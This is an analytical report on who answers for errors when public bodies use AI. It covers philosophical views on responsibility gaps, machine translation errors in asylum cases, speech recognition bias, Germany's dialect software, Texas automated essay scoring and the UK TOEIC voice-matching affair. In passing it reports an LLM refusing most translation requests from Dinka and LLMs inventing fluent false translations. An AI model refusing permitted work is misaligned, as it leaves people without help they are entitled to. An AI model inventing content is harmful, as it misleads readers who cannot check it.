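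In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard denies that the gap exists. As Da Silva summarises the argument, philosophers have concentrated too much on blame, and other practices, such as asking people for their reasons, can deal with some of the apparent gaps. The official, for example, owes the applicant an answer without being to blame. But Da Silva points out that if responsibility comes in several forms, a gap in one may remain after people have filled a gap in another.

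**Too many people are responsible.** Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver said that the death had nothing to do with him, most people would be appalled. Kiener explains this reaction by arguing that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, as every driver does. He calls this strict moral answerability because it requires no fault. Unlike under strict liability, the driver owes the family an explanation and can avoid blame by showing that he took care.

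With AI, many people meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer designs a self-driving car to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, and the owner fits fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, accelerates and skids. Neither choice would have caused the crash alone, but both people are answerable for the whole of it, because a person doesn't become less answerable when others are answerable too. By the same test, the translation program's engineers, the manager, the consultant, the project team and the official could all owe the housing applicant an answer.

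Kiener thinks this abundance is a problem in itself. It isn't practical to question everybody, and picking out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for somebody suitable to take responsibility by declaring that she will answer for the result, which gives others permission to single her out. The head of housing could do this before the council switches the programs on.

Some philosophers reject the starting point, that the blameless lorry driver is answerable. David Shoemaker denies it because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument and offers his view as the best explanation of what the driver owes. He replies to critics who say that blame is still missing that they need to show why anyone would need it once people reliably answer for what they cause. People can still be blamed if their answers reveal a fault.

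This seems right about the lorry driver, but it helps the housing applicant less. Kiener allows the answer to be little more than "I did my best and the failure was beyond my control." A bereaved family may need to hear that from the driver. The applicant could hear it from eleven people at the council and its suppliers and still not know why she can't have a flat. Many people can therefore be responsible for a decision while the accountability gap stays open.

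Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two familiar problems, depending on how one conceives of AI's agency. Either it is a problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, or it is a problem of collective responsibility, where a group as a whole can be responsible rather than its individual members.

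Da Silva recounts a case that shows why one might look to the group. Three committee members at an employee-owned firm vote on whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure. The cut requires a majority yes on each of three questions. Suppose each member votes no on a different question. All three then oppose the cut, but it goes ahead because every question passes by two votes to one. The employees can't reasonably blame any member for a result that all of them opposed, though they may still hold the firm responsible. In the same way, the council might be responsible for a refusal that none of its staff would have chosen. Reducing the AI gap to a question of group responsibility makes AI less special, but it doesn't remove the gap, because anyone who doubts that a group can be responsible will still find nobody to hold responsible.

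**Organisations create the gap themselves.** Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people have hidden by mistakenly treating a machine as a moral agent. They deny that AI makes such sinks inevitable, and blame decisions about the technology and the institution around it. They propose that public bodies should keep clear and just lines of accountability that end with humans, make sure that people can verify the system's outputs, and introduce AI only where it doesn't interfere with carrying out the law faithfully or with the long-term stability of public institutions.

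The second rule addresses the worry that nobody understands how a neural network works. If a program highlights the points where two documents conflict, a reader can check its work by reading the documents. A Portuguese speaker could have checked the council's translations in the same way.

Matthias anticipated a reply of this sort. Discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer, he wrote that nobody would need the machine if an expert had to confirm every output. This is a good objection to checking everything, but a much weaker one to checking a sample, which takes far less work and still shows what kinds of mistakes the program makes. His example also concerned rural areas with no pathologist, whereas a housing office that automates its reading already employs people who can do it.

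### Statements and promises from a chatbot

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Guido Löhr argues that chatbots open a gap of their own, even if the critics are right about lifts and cars. Suppose the council's chatbot tells the applicant that she has until Friday to send in a doctor's note, when the deadline is Wednesday. A clerk who told her this would owe her an apology or an excuse. Löhr explains that a statement commits the speaker to its truth, and a promise creates an obligation to keep it. These duties are directed, meaning the speaker owes them to the particular person addressed. Someone who breaks a promise to mow a neighbour's lawn normally answers only to the neighbour, whereas a reckless driver can be answerable to society at large. The chatbot doesn't seem capable of owing anyone anything, so it is unclear who owes the applicant this duty.

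Most philosophers who have written about this hold some version of the proxy view, in which a person or organisation speaks through the machine. Löhr quotes Philip Nickel, who calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for its promises. He also quotes Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who say that the machine speaks on behalf of the engineers who designed it and that people, groups or corporations are ultimately responsible. When an organisation uses a chatbot in its own work, the obvious speaker is the organisation, so on this view the council would have told the applicant the wrong day.

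Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. His objections concern an imaginary Alexa 2.0, which takes about a year to adapt to its owner and comes with a manual warning that it will make mistakes:

- It tells its owner that the sun is shining, and it isn't.
- The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, because the device is still learning, as advertised.
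- It promises to buy a new product when it comes out and then fails to do so. Amazon can check whether the program works but can't find out why it broke the promise.

In each case Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible for the particular statement or promise, although Amazon would be liable if the device never improved. He concludes that people must either extend the notion of responsibility to cover the chatbot itself or accept that it never really states or promises anything, which would leave them with no words for what it does. He prefers to extend the notion.

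The examples show that Amazon may not be at fault, but it may still owe the user something. An employer often has to honour what a clerk says at the counter, even if it didn't foresee the statement and has no access to the clerk's brain. The Alexa example also depends heavily on the manual, because the owner bought the device knowing that it would make mistakes for a year. The housing applicant accepted no such terms, and the council put the chatbot on its website so that people would rely on it.

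The other side of the dilemma is also less puzzling than Löhr suggests. A sign in the council's lobby with the wrong deadline on it makes no statement itself, but the council clearly has to correct it. Holding the chatbot responsible as well would do little for the applicant, because only the council can give her until Friday. Löhr's argument is more persuasive for a companion app that chats about its user's life, where it is harder to say whose business the conversation is part of. Courts have had to decide whether organisations can disown what their chatbots tell people, but the moral case against letting a public office do so is already strong.

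### Two offices with the same summariser

Suppose two councils, Harwick and Penbrook, buy the same LLM summariser for housing applications.

Harwick's manager watches a sales demonstration and starts using the program the following Monday. Nobody checks its summaries against the files. The program omits the doctor's note from one in ten applications that include one, and the council refuses a man with a serious heart condition.

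Matthias's second step fails here. The manager could not have predicted that the program would omit this man's note, but he could easily have discovered that it was omitting notes. If he had checked 50 applications with doctors' notes, the chance of seeing no omission would have been 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. He also controlled the risk in Himmelreich's sense, because the program would not have summarised anything without his order. He cannot plead that supervision was too expensive, because his staff were reading whole files until the previous Friday. This is ordinary negligence, and if he blames the AI he is close to agency laundering. The supplier may share the blame if it knew about the omissions and gave no warning.

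Matthias now appears to see the responsibility gap as a question of power as well as control. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple. That remark fits Harwick better than his original argument does, because the people responsible at Harwick exist and the difficulty is holding them to account.

Penbrook takes more care. Its staff compare 400 summaries with the files, find the missing notes, rewrite the program's instructions and test another 400 without finding an omission. They know the program may still omit something. Finding no omissions in 400 files is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, or about 22 omissions among 3,000 applications a year. So a member of staff checks every twentieth summary, and each refusal letter explains how to have a person reread the file.

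Then a woman applies with a note from a hospital in Bangkok, dated 2569, the Thai calendar year for 2026. The program treats the date as an error and leaves the note out. Penbrook refuses her application, and she spends six weeks in a hostel before her application is reread and the decision reversed. None of the test files contained such a date, and nobody at the council or the supplier had thought of it.

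The second step is much more plausible in this case, at least for the particular error, and blaming anyone at Penbrook would be unfair. A clerk who had thrown the note away without asking about the date would have been responsible, so Himmelreich's first and third conditions hold. Whether there is a gap depends on the second, that nobody is responsible. On Himmelreich's own account, the manager is partly responsible, because she knowingly accepted a small risk of wrong refusals and could have declined it. She can give a reason for accepting it, perhaps that applicants now wait four days for a decision instead of three weeks, though the woman may dispute that reason. Kiener would add that the council owes the woman an acknowledgement, whether or not it was at fault. The council also owes her the corrected decision, which a short apology in Kiener's sense would not have provided.

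The only thing missing is someone to blame, and it's doubtful that anyone needs one. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the risk was as low as technology allowed and everyone took reasonable precautions. The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that people should sometimes welcome such gaps. If the council fully answers for the error and corrects it, Penbrook's case looks more like an accident than a real responsibility gap.

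Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that the comparison with bridges assumes an answer to the disputed question of what counts as reasonable care with AI. Engineers have long-established standards for bridges. It is much less clear whether 400 files are enough to test a summariser, whether the test set should have included foreign documents, or how often to repeat the test after an update. Until these questions are settled, a manager like Harwick's can claim to have been as unlucky as Penbrook's, and the man with the heart condition will need to see the test records to prove otherwise.

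## Who is left out by machine translation and speech recognition?

None of Penbrook's 400 test files contained a Thai date, so they could not be used to check how Thai dates were handled. An organisation that relies on a supplier's overall accuracy figure takes the same risk with whole groups of people, because the supplier's tests may have left them out.

Suppose a speech recognition program transcribes 98% of words correctly for nine tenths of the council's callers and 68% for the other tenth. If each caller says about the same number of words, its average accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. In every 1,000 words the program gets 50 wrong, and 32 of those come from the smaller group, so a tenth of the callers get almost two thirds of the errors. If the supplier then improves the program from 98% to 99% for the larger group, the average rises to 95.9%, but nothing changes for the callers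 who have the most trouble.

### Why some languages and accents do worse

Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, found much wider gaps. They used COVID-19 information in 30 languages to test models that anyone can download and run, which suits aid groups with little money. Their main measure was a version of BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a human translation. A score of about 30 usually means a reader can understand the text.

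Meta's translation model NLLB averaged 41 when translating into English, but it scored 57 for Iranian Persian and only 6 for Dari, the closely related variety that many Afghans speak. Another model, Aya-101, scored 34 on the same Dari sentences, so better translation is possible. NLLB also scored 14 for Latin American Spanish, which is so implausibly low that a set-up mistake may explain some of these failures. An aid group could make the same mistake and would not be able to detect it from the average score.

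Uneven errors come mainly from training data. Clean pairs of original and translated sentences are often hardest to obtain for the languages that most need better translation, according to *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026). Speech recognition has a similar problem with accents and dialects. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes the higher error rates for African American speakers mainly to training recordings of Standard American English, most of them from white speakers.

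More recordings may not be enough. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites work on Dutch and Mandarin in which differences in pronunciation explained only a fraction of the gap between groups. Grammar matters too. In African American English, "they be fighting" means they fight regularly, and speech recognition systems often miss this use of "be". If a tenant said it about her neighbours, a transcript that left out "be" could make regular fighting look like a single incident.

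### Asylum claims in Dari, Pashto and Spanish

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes the case of a Pashto-speaking refugee who sought asylum in the US. She had told interviewers that she went through a certain event alone, but her written application seemed to mention other people. The judge considered the discrepancy serious enough to reject her claim. The translator Uma Mirkhail, who worked with her in 2020 after the ruling, went over the documents and found that a translation program had changed "I" to "we".

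Mirkhail works with Respond Crisis Translation, a collective that translates for migrants and campaigns for their right to interpreters. The group describes another case in *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*. A survivor of domestic violence said she had been abused by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also colloquial for "my father". The program translated this as "my boss", and officials initially denied her asylum. This error is especially hard to spot because any Spanish dictionary would give the same translation.

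A third case involves a Brazilian whom Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, calls Carlos. He can't read or write, so he dictated his asylum application into a tablet with a translation app while in immigration detention in California, where he spent six months. The form that reached the court had the wrong city and state and reversed some of his sentences. His translator believes these errors led officials to reject his first requests for release.

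No one has published a figure for how much money machine translation saved in these cases. The group's founder, Ariel Koren, told Context that contractors and large aid organisations have "an immense amount of incentive to cut costs". The applicants suffered the consequences of the errors and were badly placed to discover them. The Pashto speaker needed a translator to find hers. Her interview exposed the discrepancy, but the judge took it as evidence against her.

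All three accounts come from one advocacy group, which supplies human translators as the remedy. They show that such errors happen, but not how often. The most quoted figure, that machine translation caused problems in 40% of Afghan asylum cases, is an estimate Koren passed on to Context from one translator, based on the cases he had worked on. Rest of World reports a separate prediction by a member of the group's Afghan team that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong if people relied on machines. Neither figure comes from a count of cases. Google responded that it tests every language it supports to a high standard and offers the service free of charge.

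Since then, the US has made applicants more responsible for translation and given the written application more weight. Since September 2023, applicants in the affirmative process (for people not already facing deportation proceedings) have had to bring their own interpreter to the interview if they are not fluent in English, according to USCIS's *Affirmative Asylum Applicants Must Provide Interpreters Starting Sept. 13*. Under DHS's *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026), officials can send some of these applications to an immigration court without an interview. The department expects more than 132,000 such referrals a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS allows asylum officers to bypass some interviews* (2026), and four legal organisations sued in August to stop them. An applicant can still explain herself to the judge, since a referral isn't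 a denial, but she loses an earlier chance to notice that the form doesn't contain what she said.

### What has improved since 2023

The programs have improved in some directions. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google's and Microsoft's translation services in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and added several LLMs to the latest round. These are the best BLEU scores that any system achieved:

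| Translation | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dari to English | 31 | 42 |
| Pashto to English | 41 | 43 |
| English to Dari | 17 | 22 |
| English to Pashto | 26 | 25 |

An official who reads a Dari statement in English is therefore much better off than three years ago, but an applicant who reads the official's questions in Dari or Pashto is not, because both scores are still below the 30 that the researchers require for a usable translation. Ticona and Anastasopoulos found the same imbalance, and worry that the tools are better at getting information out of people in a crisis than at giving them instructions. The imbalance also makes errors harder to find, because an applicant who wants to check her English statement by machine has to translate it back in the weaker direction.

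A program can get a higher BLEU score and still get the pronouns wrong. Suppose the correct translation is "I crossed the border at night and walked to the nearest town", and a program outputs the same sentence with "we". BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words, and here 11 of 12, 10 of 11, 9 of 10 and 8 of 9 match. The product of these fractions is 8/12, and its fourth root is about 0.90, so the sentence scores about 90. The researchers' scale rates anything above 60 as often better than a human translation.

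The test sentences also come from medical texts, Wikipedia and similar sources. They have been public since 2020, so some systems may have seen them in training. But several of the LLMs were small, cheap versions, and the researchers turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, so stronger models may do better.

An organisation can't test a program once and then rely on the result. Google's score for Somali into English fell from 38 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, then rose to 40 in 2026. An office that approved it in 2023 would have had no reason to suspect the drop. Few offices can test every language. Bansal and colleagues report that some emergency managers had a native speaker of one language on staff and judged a tool such as Google Translate across all languages by its performance in that one.

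LLMs sometimes invent sentences when they translate from languages with very little training data. GPT-4o translated a Nigerian Fulfulde sentence meaning "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." Gemini turned a sentence about ways to measure mortality into a claim that people were using tricks to inflate the death toll. Both results are good English, so a reader who doesn't know Fulfulde has little reason to doubt them. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to translate 62% of the sentences from Dinka, a language of South Sudan. A refusal is frustrating, but at least the user learns that she needs a translator.

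### Speech recognition

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft all had higher error rates for African American speakers than for white speakers.

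Later measurements still show gaps. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four companies' systems on recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the US. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, an Indigenous people, and 23% for Chicano speakers. The gaps varied between systems, although the paper calls them consistent. IBM's system had the same error rate, 21%, for white and African American speakers. Amazon's error rate for its worst-served group was 13%, lower than Apple's 14% for white speakers. An organisation could therefore help every group by changing supplier, if it tested the systems on people like its own callers. Amazon's error rate for Chicano speakers was still almost double its rate for white speakers.

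Some speech recognition programs, such as OpenAI's Whisper, generate a transcript piece by piece, much as an LLM generates an answer, so they can insert fluent sentences that nobody said, for example during a pause or a noisy passage. Word error rate counts these insertions, but an invented threat raises it no more than a few extra filler words. The speaker would recognise the invention at once but rarely sees the transcript.

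### An automated interview with a deaf applicant

A woman known as D.K. may have lost a promotion because of an automated transcript. She is Pawnee and deaf, speaks English with a deaf accent, and worked for several tax seasons at Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) gives her account. In her first year, Intuit used software to transcribe her calls and check how closely she followed a script. She got low marks because the software transcribed her speech incorrectly. Her supervisors told her that nothing could be done about the measurement, and the company moved her from phone calls to text chat.

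D.K. later led a team that supported about 400 colleagues, received a bonus every year, and warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that the company's video interviews might exclude disabled applicants. When she applied to become a manager in 2024, she had to take one of these interviews. The supplier, HireVue, plays recorded questions and records the answers. According to the complaint, its software can transcribe the answers, a second program interprets the transcript, and a third scores the applicant. D.K. asked for a human captioner to help her follow the questions, and says that Intuit refused. She didn't get the job, and the feedback advised her to "practice active listening".

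The complaint cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. The study didn't test HireVue's software on D.K.'s voice, and the complaint says only that her transcript was "likely" to be inaccurate. Intuit denies the allegations, according to the American Society of Employers' *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants*, and so does HireVue, according to New England Biz Law Update's *Deaf woman alleges AI bias in video interview process* (2025). The complaint went to Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, the case page of her lawyers, Public Justice, lists no outcome.

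An automated interview saves a manager's time, and a human captioner would have slightly reduced that saving. Without one, D.K. missed out on a promotion, if the allegations are true. She and her manager could identify the first error because she knew she had followed the script, and they could compare it with the software's result. An interview has no script, so to find out whether the program misheard her, she would need the recording and the transcript, which the companies control.

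### Germany's dialect recognition software

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees uses software called DIAS that treats an asylum seeker's accent as evidence of origin, whereas most speech recognition treats it as an obstacle to getting the words right. If an asylum seeker over 14 has no identity documents, or the office suspects they are false, staff can ask the person to describe a picture over the phone for two or three minutes. DIAS compares the recording with statistical models of several dialects and outputs probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes this procedure.

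The office had a backlog of nearly 430,000 applications when it announced the software in 2017 and hoped to clear them faster, according to International Business Times' *Germany to use speech recognition software to trace origin of refugees*. It used DIAS in 29,632 cases in 2022 but in only 2,431 in the first half of 2024, so any time DIAS saves now is in a small part of the office's work.

*Registration of the asylum application* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026) gives recognition rates for 2022 of about 80% for Arabic dialects, 77% for Pashto and 73% for Dari, so the software misidentified roughly one Dari speaker in four that year. The Arabic rate rose to 87% in 2023, and the office stopped using the software for Pashto that April. Mark Liberman, who directs the centre that supplies most of the training data, said that drawing clear lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably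 pretty much hopeless", though he added that he was no expert on Persian languages (AlgorithmWatch, *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*).

In the first half of 2024, 91% of the reports supported what applicants had said about their origin. This figure measures agreement, although Riemer and colleagues present it as an improvement in accuracy. A report that contradicts an applicant may be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people take the test, 50 of them lie about their origin, and the software identifies 87% of dialects correctly. If every error about an honest applicant contradicts their story, the software contradicts about 124 of the 950 honest applicants and about 44 of the 50 liars. Roughly three quarters of the people it contradicts are telling the truth. The real share of liars is unknown, and confusing two neighbouring dialects won't always contradict a person's story, but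 an officer still shouldn't treat a contradictory report as an 87% chance that the applicant lied.

Under the office's guidelines, officers may use a report only as an indication, alongside other evidence, and a contradictory report should lead to more specific questions in the interview. DW's *Refugee agency unveils ID technology* quotes a similar defence from 2017, that the tools show officers whom to question more thoroughly. This is a reasonable use of an uncertain result, and a supportive report may help an applicant who has no passport. But according to Verfassungsblog, the office can't say exactly how much weight the reports carry in final decisions, and it doesn't properly train its staff in how the software works or where it fails. People who grew up near a border or lived in several countries are especially likely to get a misleading result.

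Unlike the Pashto speaker with the mistranslated form, an applicant whom DIAS misidentifies knows immediately that the result is wrong, because she knows where she grew up. She can object at the interview, but it is hard to prove the error because she can't examine how the software classified her voice. The results of a university's 2024 evaluation of the system remain unpublished.

### When the alternative is no interpreter

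Defenders of these tools can reply that the alternative is often no interpreter at all. *Improving Language Access in the U.S. Asylum System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes a father from Guatemala whom a US agent separated from his daughter when no adequate interpreter was available. It took weeks, a DNA test and confirmation of a birth certificate from the consulate to reunite them. Even a poor translation app might have helped him. Carlos, a detainee, could not talk to officials or even other detainees for months before he got help. Human translators can't meet the demand. Tarjimly, a non-profit that connects refugees with volunteers, saw requests for Afghan languages quadruple in 2022.

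This is a good argument for a detainee with a tablet and nobody to talk to, but a much weaker one for a government, which decides whether to pay for interpreters. In 2025 the US immigration agency cancelled a telephone interpreting contract that served callers who were often trying to correct errors in their work authorisation papers. Government Executive (2025) reported that the agency had already committed $422,000 of a possible $587,000, so cancelling saved at most $165,000. An opinion piece from the Lowy Institute warns that states can blame such failures on the limits of the technology when they result from a policy choice.

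The reply also depends on what happens to the translation. If Carlos uses an app to ask for a doctor and the guard looks puzzled, he can try again. But a mistake in an asylum form stays in the file, where an official may later compare it with an interview, or an LLM may repeat it in a summary. An office that must use machine translation can at least label the text as machine-translated and keep the original statement or recording with it. Then, if a claim is about to be rejected over a single "we", a translator can check what the applicant said.

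## Who is wrongly judged by automated language tests and detectors?

A translation program that changes "I" to "we" misreports what somebody said. Other programs assess the language itself, by marking school essays or flagging a voice or a piece of writing as not the candidate's own. A candidate who disagrees may have to prove that her essay deserved a higher mark, or that she spoke or wrote the words herself, but the organisation that judged her often holds most of the evidence.

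### How an essay scorer learns

An automated scorer learns from essays that people have marked, adjusting the weight it gives each feature of the text until its predictions are as close as possible to the human marks. It then gives a new essay roughly the mark that essays with similar features received.

Texas uses an automated scorer for written answers in its state school tests (STAAR). According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine measures spelling, grammar, paragraphing and sentence variety, along with features linked to meaning. Two people normally mark each essay, so one model imitates the first marker and another imitates the second. Each model outputs a probability for every possible mark, and the engine picks the most probable total.

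Suppose the first model gives an essay's grammar a 20% chance of scoring 0, 50% of 1 and 30% of 2, and the second gives it 10%, 60% and 30%. The total is 2 if the scores are 0 + 2, 1 + 1 or 2 + 0, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 39%. This is the most likely total, so the pupil gets 2 out of 4. By the engine's estimate, there was a 61% chance that two human markers would have given a different total.

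The features work because pupils who argue well also tend to spell well and vary their sentences. But if a pupil tells a story as a string of misspelt text messages because her narrator is seven years old, her essay has the features of a weak one. A human marker might see that she did it on purpose. A former Texas marker quoted in The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* recalls that a fantasy narrative could once get full credit. He suspects the engine marks "flowery" writing too low, but offers no examples.

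The engine has a safeguard for such essays. Another model estimates whether each score would match a human's, and the least certain tenth of answers go to people. But that model bases its estimate on the pattern of the engine's outputs, so if both scoring models wrongly give the text-message story a low score with high confidence, the story won't go to a human reader.

Answers full of unfamiliar words also go to human experts. In 2024 the experts gave between 97% and 100% of these answers a score of zero. The agency has suggested that such answers may not need a human reader in future. That would save money, but the few answers that deserve marks would not get them.

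### Texas school essays

Texas redesigned its tests in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state's education agency expected automated marking to save $15–20 million a year. The agency later told The Austin Chronicle that it had hired almost 10,000 fewer markers and saved about $9.8 million.

In spring 2024 the engine scored 9.7 million answers in reading and writing. Human markers also scored 28.2% of them, and in those cases the human mark counted. About 10% of essays got an automatic zero that no person reviewed, mostly because they had fewer than nine words or were mainly copied from the question paper. An answer written mainly in Spanish on the English test also got zero this way.

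School districts soon complained about the number of zeros. On one high school English test in autumn 2023, eight in ten written answers got no points, according to The Dallas Express. WFAA's *TEA says new STAAR computer scoring worked* reports that the share of Dallas fifth graders who scored zero on the essay rose from 25% to 49% in a year. The agency replied that zeros had fallen in some other grades and that the fifth-grade question was probably harder. It had also changed the rules so that an incoherent answer, not just a blank one, could get zero.

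The agency's own data support this for the fifth-grade essays. Human markers scored a random sample of about 34,000 of them without seeing the engine's marks. Their average mark for ideas was 1.73 out of 6, and the engine's was 1.75. The comparison leaves out the automatic zeros, but those made up only about 7% of fifth-grade essays. Across the state, the engine was clearly not much harsher than the human markers, though something may still have gone wrong in Dallas.

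The engine's marks also matched human marks about as closely for pupils still learning English as for other groups. But if the human markers undervalue some pupils' English, an engine that reproduces their marks perfectly will undervalue it too.

The Dallas school district asked for humans to re-mark more than 4,600 answers in 2024, and about 43% gained points. In 2025 it sent 5,420 tests for re-marking, and 35% received higher scores, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). At one high school, seven pupils went from failing their English test to passing it.

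An increase in 35% of re-marked tests is weak evidence that the engine is too harsh, because districts choose which tests to send and the agency never lowers a mark on review. In the 2024 sample, the engine and the human markers gave an essay the same mark for ideas in only 49–59% of cases. If the disagreements went equally in both directions, between a fifth and a quarter of a random batch would gain from re-marking, and the ban on lower marks would hide the losses. The results for Dallas's third graders are stronger evidence. Of roughly 450 tests, 85% went up, and nearly 40% rose by at least 4 points out of 10.

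The review costs $50 if the mark stays the same. The principal of the Dallas high school said that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk the money, so the district took the risk for them. If neither the parents nor the district will risk the fee, the pupil keeps the automated mark.

A group of Texas school districts sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on the 2024 tests, but lost in the state's Fifteenth Court of Appeals (*Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*, 2025). The districts had to show that the education commissioner was acting unlawfully. Their administrators testified about puzzling results, but they brought no expert in testing. The state's experts defended automated scoring over 160 pages of testimony. The court added that re-marking shows whether a person and the scoring engine agree, but not which of them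 was right.

That is correct, and it also makes an essay mark almost impossible to refute. The districts had asked the agency for data on zeros and re-marking, which an expert would have needed. The majority rejected the request, comparing it to fishing in a pond of millions of answers. A dissenting judge would have allowed part of it.

In December 2025, 38 schools in Arlington got higher ratings after human markers reviewed their tests, and some went from an F to a D. Some marking errors don't come from the engine. In 2026 the agency's annual review raised scores on 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, and The Texas Tribune reports that the engine had marked none of the answers involved. The agency checked these answers itself, so no parent had to suspect an error first.

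An error is easier to prove when a question has a correct answer. Times Higher Education's *IELTS fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026) reports that England's exams regulator fined Cambridge English over an English test that universities use for admissions. Between August 2023 and September 2025, its automated system wrongly marked 93,865 listening and reading responses, which affected the results in about two thirds of cases. The regulator could establish the error and impose a penalty, so candidates didn't have to win an argument about the quality of their English.

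### The British TOEIC affair

In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed widespread cheating at two English test centres in Britain. Visa applicants had paid stand-ins to take the spoken part of the TOEIC, a test run by the US company Educational Testing Service (ETS). At the Home Office's request, ETS searched its recordings with voice recognition software, which compared speakers' voices and ignored what they said. If the same voice seemed to appear on several candidates' tests, ETS assumed it belonged to a professional stand-in. It labelled results "invalid" when it regarded the evidence of cheating as certain, and many others "questionable".

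The National Audit Office (2019), which scrutinises public spending, found that ETS had placed 97% of 58,458 tests in one of these categories. Either almost everyone had cheated or the method was flagging far too many people, and the Home Office needed to find out which before it acted. According to passages from the audit published by the campaign group Migrant Voice, it spent two years revoking visas without expert assurance that the voice evidence was valid.

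In *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office*, the High Court judge Williams (2026) says the Home Office cancelled or refused permission to stay in over 40,000 cases, while the audit office counted more than 35,000. DW, citing the audit, reported that by 2019 the government had forcibly removed 2,468 people and that at least 11,356 had left the country.

Experts disagreed widely about the software's error rate. According to EachOther, an expert commissioned by the National Union of Students in 2015 thought it could be wrong in up to 20% of cases, while one hired by the Home Office in 2016 put the figure at 1%. Across 40,000 decisions, these rates would mean between 400 and 8,000 mistakes.

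Many of the accused had trouble getting a hearing. The Home Office at first denied the claimants in the 2026 case any right of appeal, according to *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office*, by Garden Court Chambers, whose barristers represented them. Others could appeal only from abroad, which a court found inadequate in December 2017.

In a tribunal, the burden of proof moved back and forth in three steps, which Williams sets out:

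1. The Home Office had to produce enough evidence to raise the question of cheating.
2. The accused person then had to offer an innocent explanation with a minimum level of plausibility.
3. If she did, the Home Office had to show that her explanation was probably false.

Formally, the Home Office had to prove its case. But in the early cases it could meet the first step with general statements from two officials and a spreadsheet look-up showing that ETS had called the person's test invalid. The person accused then had to explain away a voice match on a recording she couldn't hear, and it is hard to see what she could say except that she had taken the test.

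ETS later released recordings to the people concerned, and some heard a stranger's voice, which could mean either that they had cheated or that ETS had sent the wrong file. To argue that the file was wrong, a former student had to challenge a company's storage system she had never seen. Computing experts told a tribunal in September 2016 that the file names contained no explicit link between a recording and a candidate, and that there were no audit logs.

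The Upper Tribunal reached different conclusions in different cases. In April 2016 it found "multiple frailties" in the Home Office's evidence and said the evidence passed the first step only by an "admittedly narrow margin", and the two accused men won. That September, it found another man's account demonstrably false. In 2022 it examined the evidence again and concluded there was no good reason to doubt that the evidence accurately identified cheats.

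That last ruling, after years of challenges, makes it unlikely that most of the accused were innocent, although a group of MPs who investigated had judged the evidence unsafe. The ruling doesn't establish how many were innocent. The Home Office never tracked why it let some accused people stay, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office may have deported innocent students after English test scandal*. Some had disproved the allegation and others had won on human rights grounds, so even the number who cleared their names is uncertain.

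PoliticsHome's *Home Office slammed over 'staggering' rush to accuse international students of cheating* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee questioned the Home Office in 2019 and accused it of rushing to act on unchecked evidence with a "staggering" lack of concern for those affected. The committee put the cost to the public at about £21 million, of which the Home Office had recovered £1.6 million from ETS.

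Some of the accused later sued for damages, and the Home Office defended itself by alleging again that they had cheated. In June 2026 Williams ruled that it couldn't make this allegation against two men whose appeals a tribunal had already allowed. She applied issue estoppel, the rule that parties can't reopen a question that a court or tribunal has decided between them. She let the Home Office repeat the allegation against a third man, because it had withdrawn its decision against him just before his hearing and no tribunal had ever ruled on whether he cheated.

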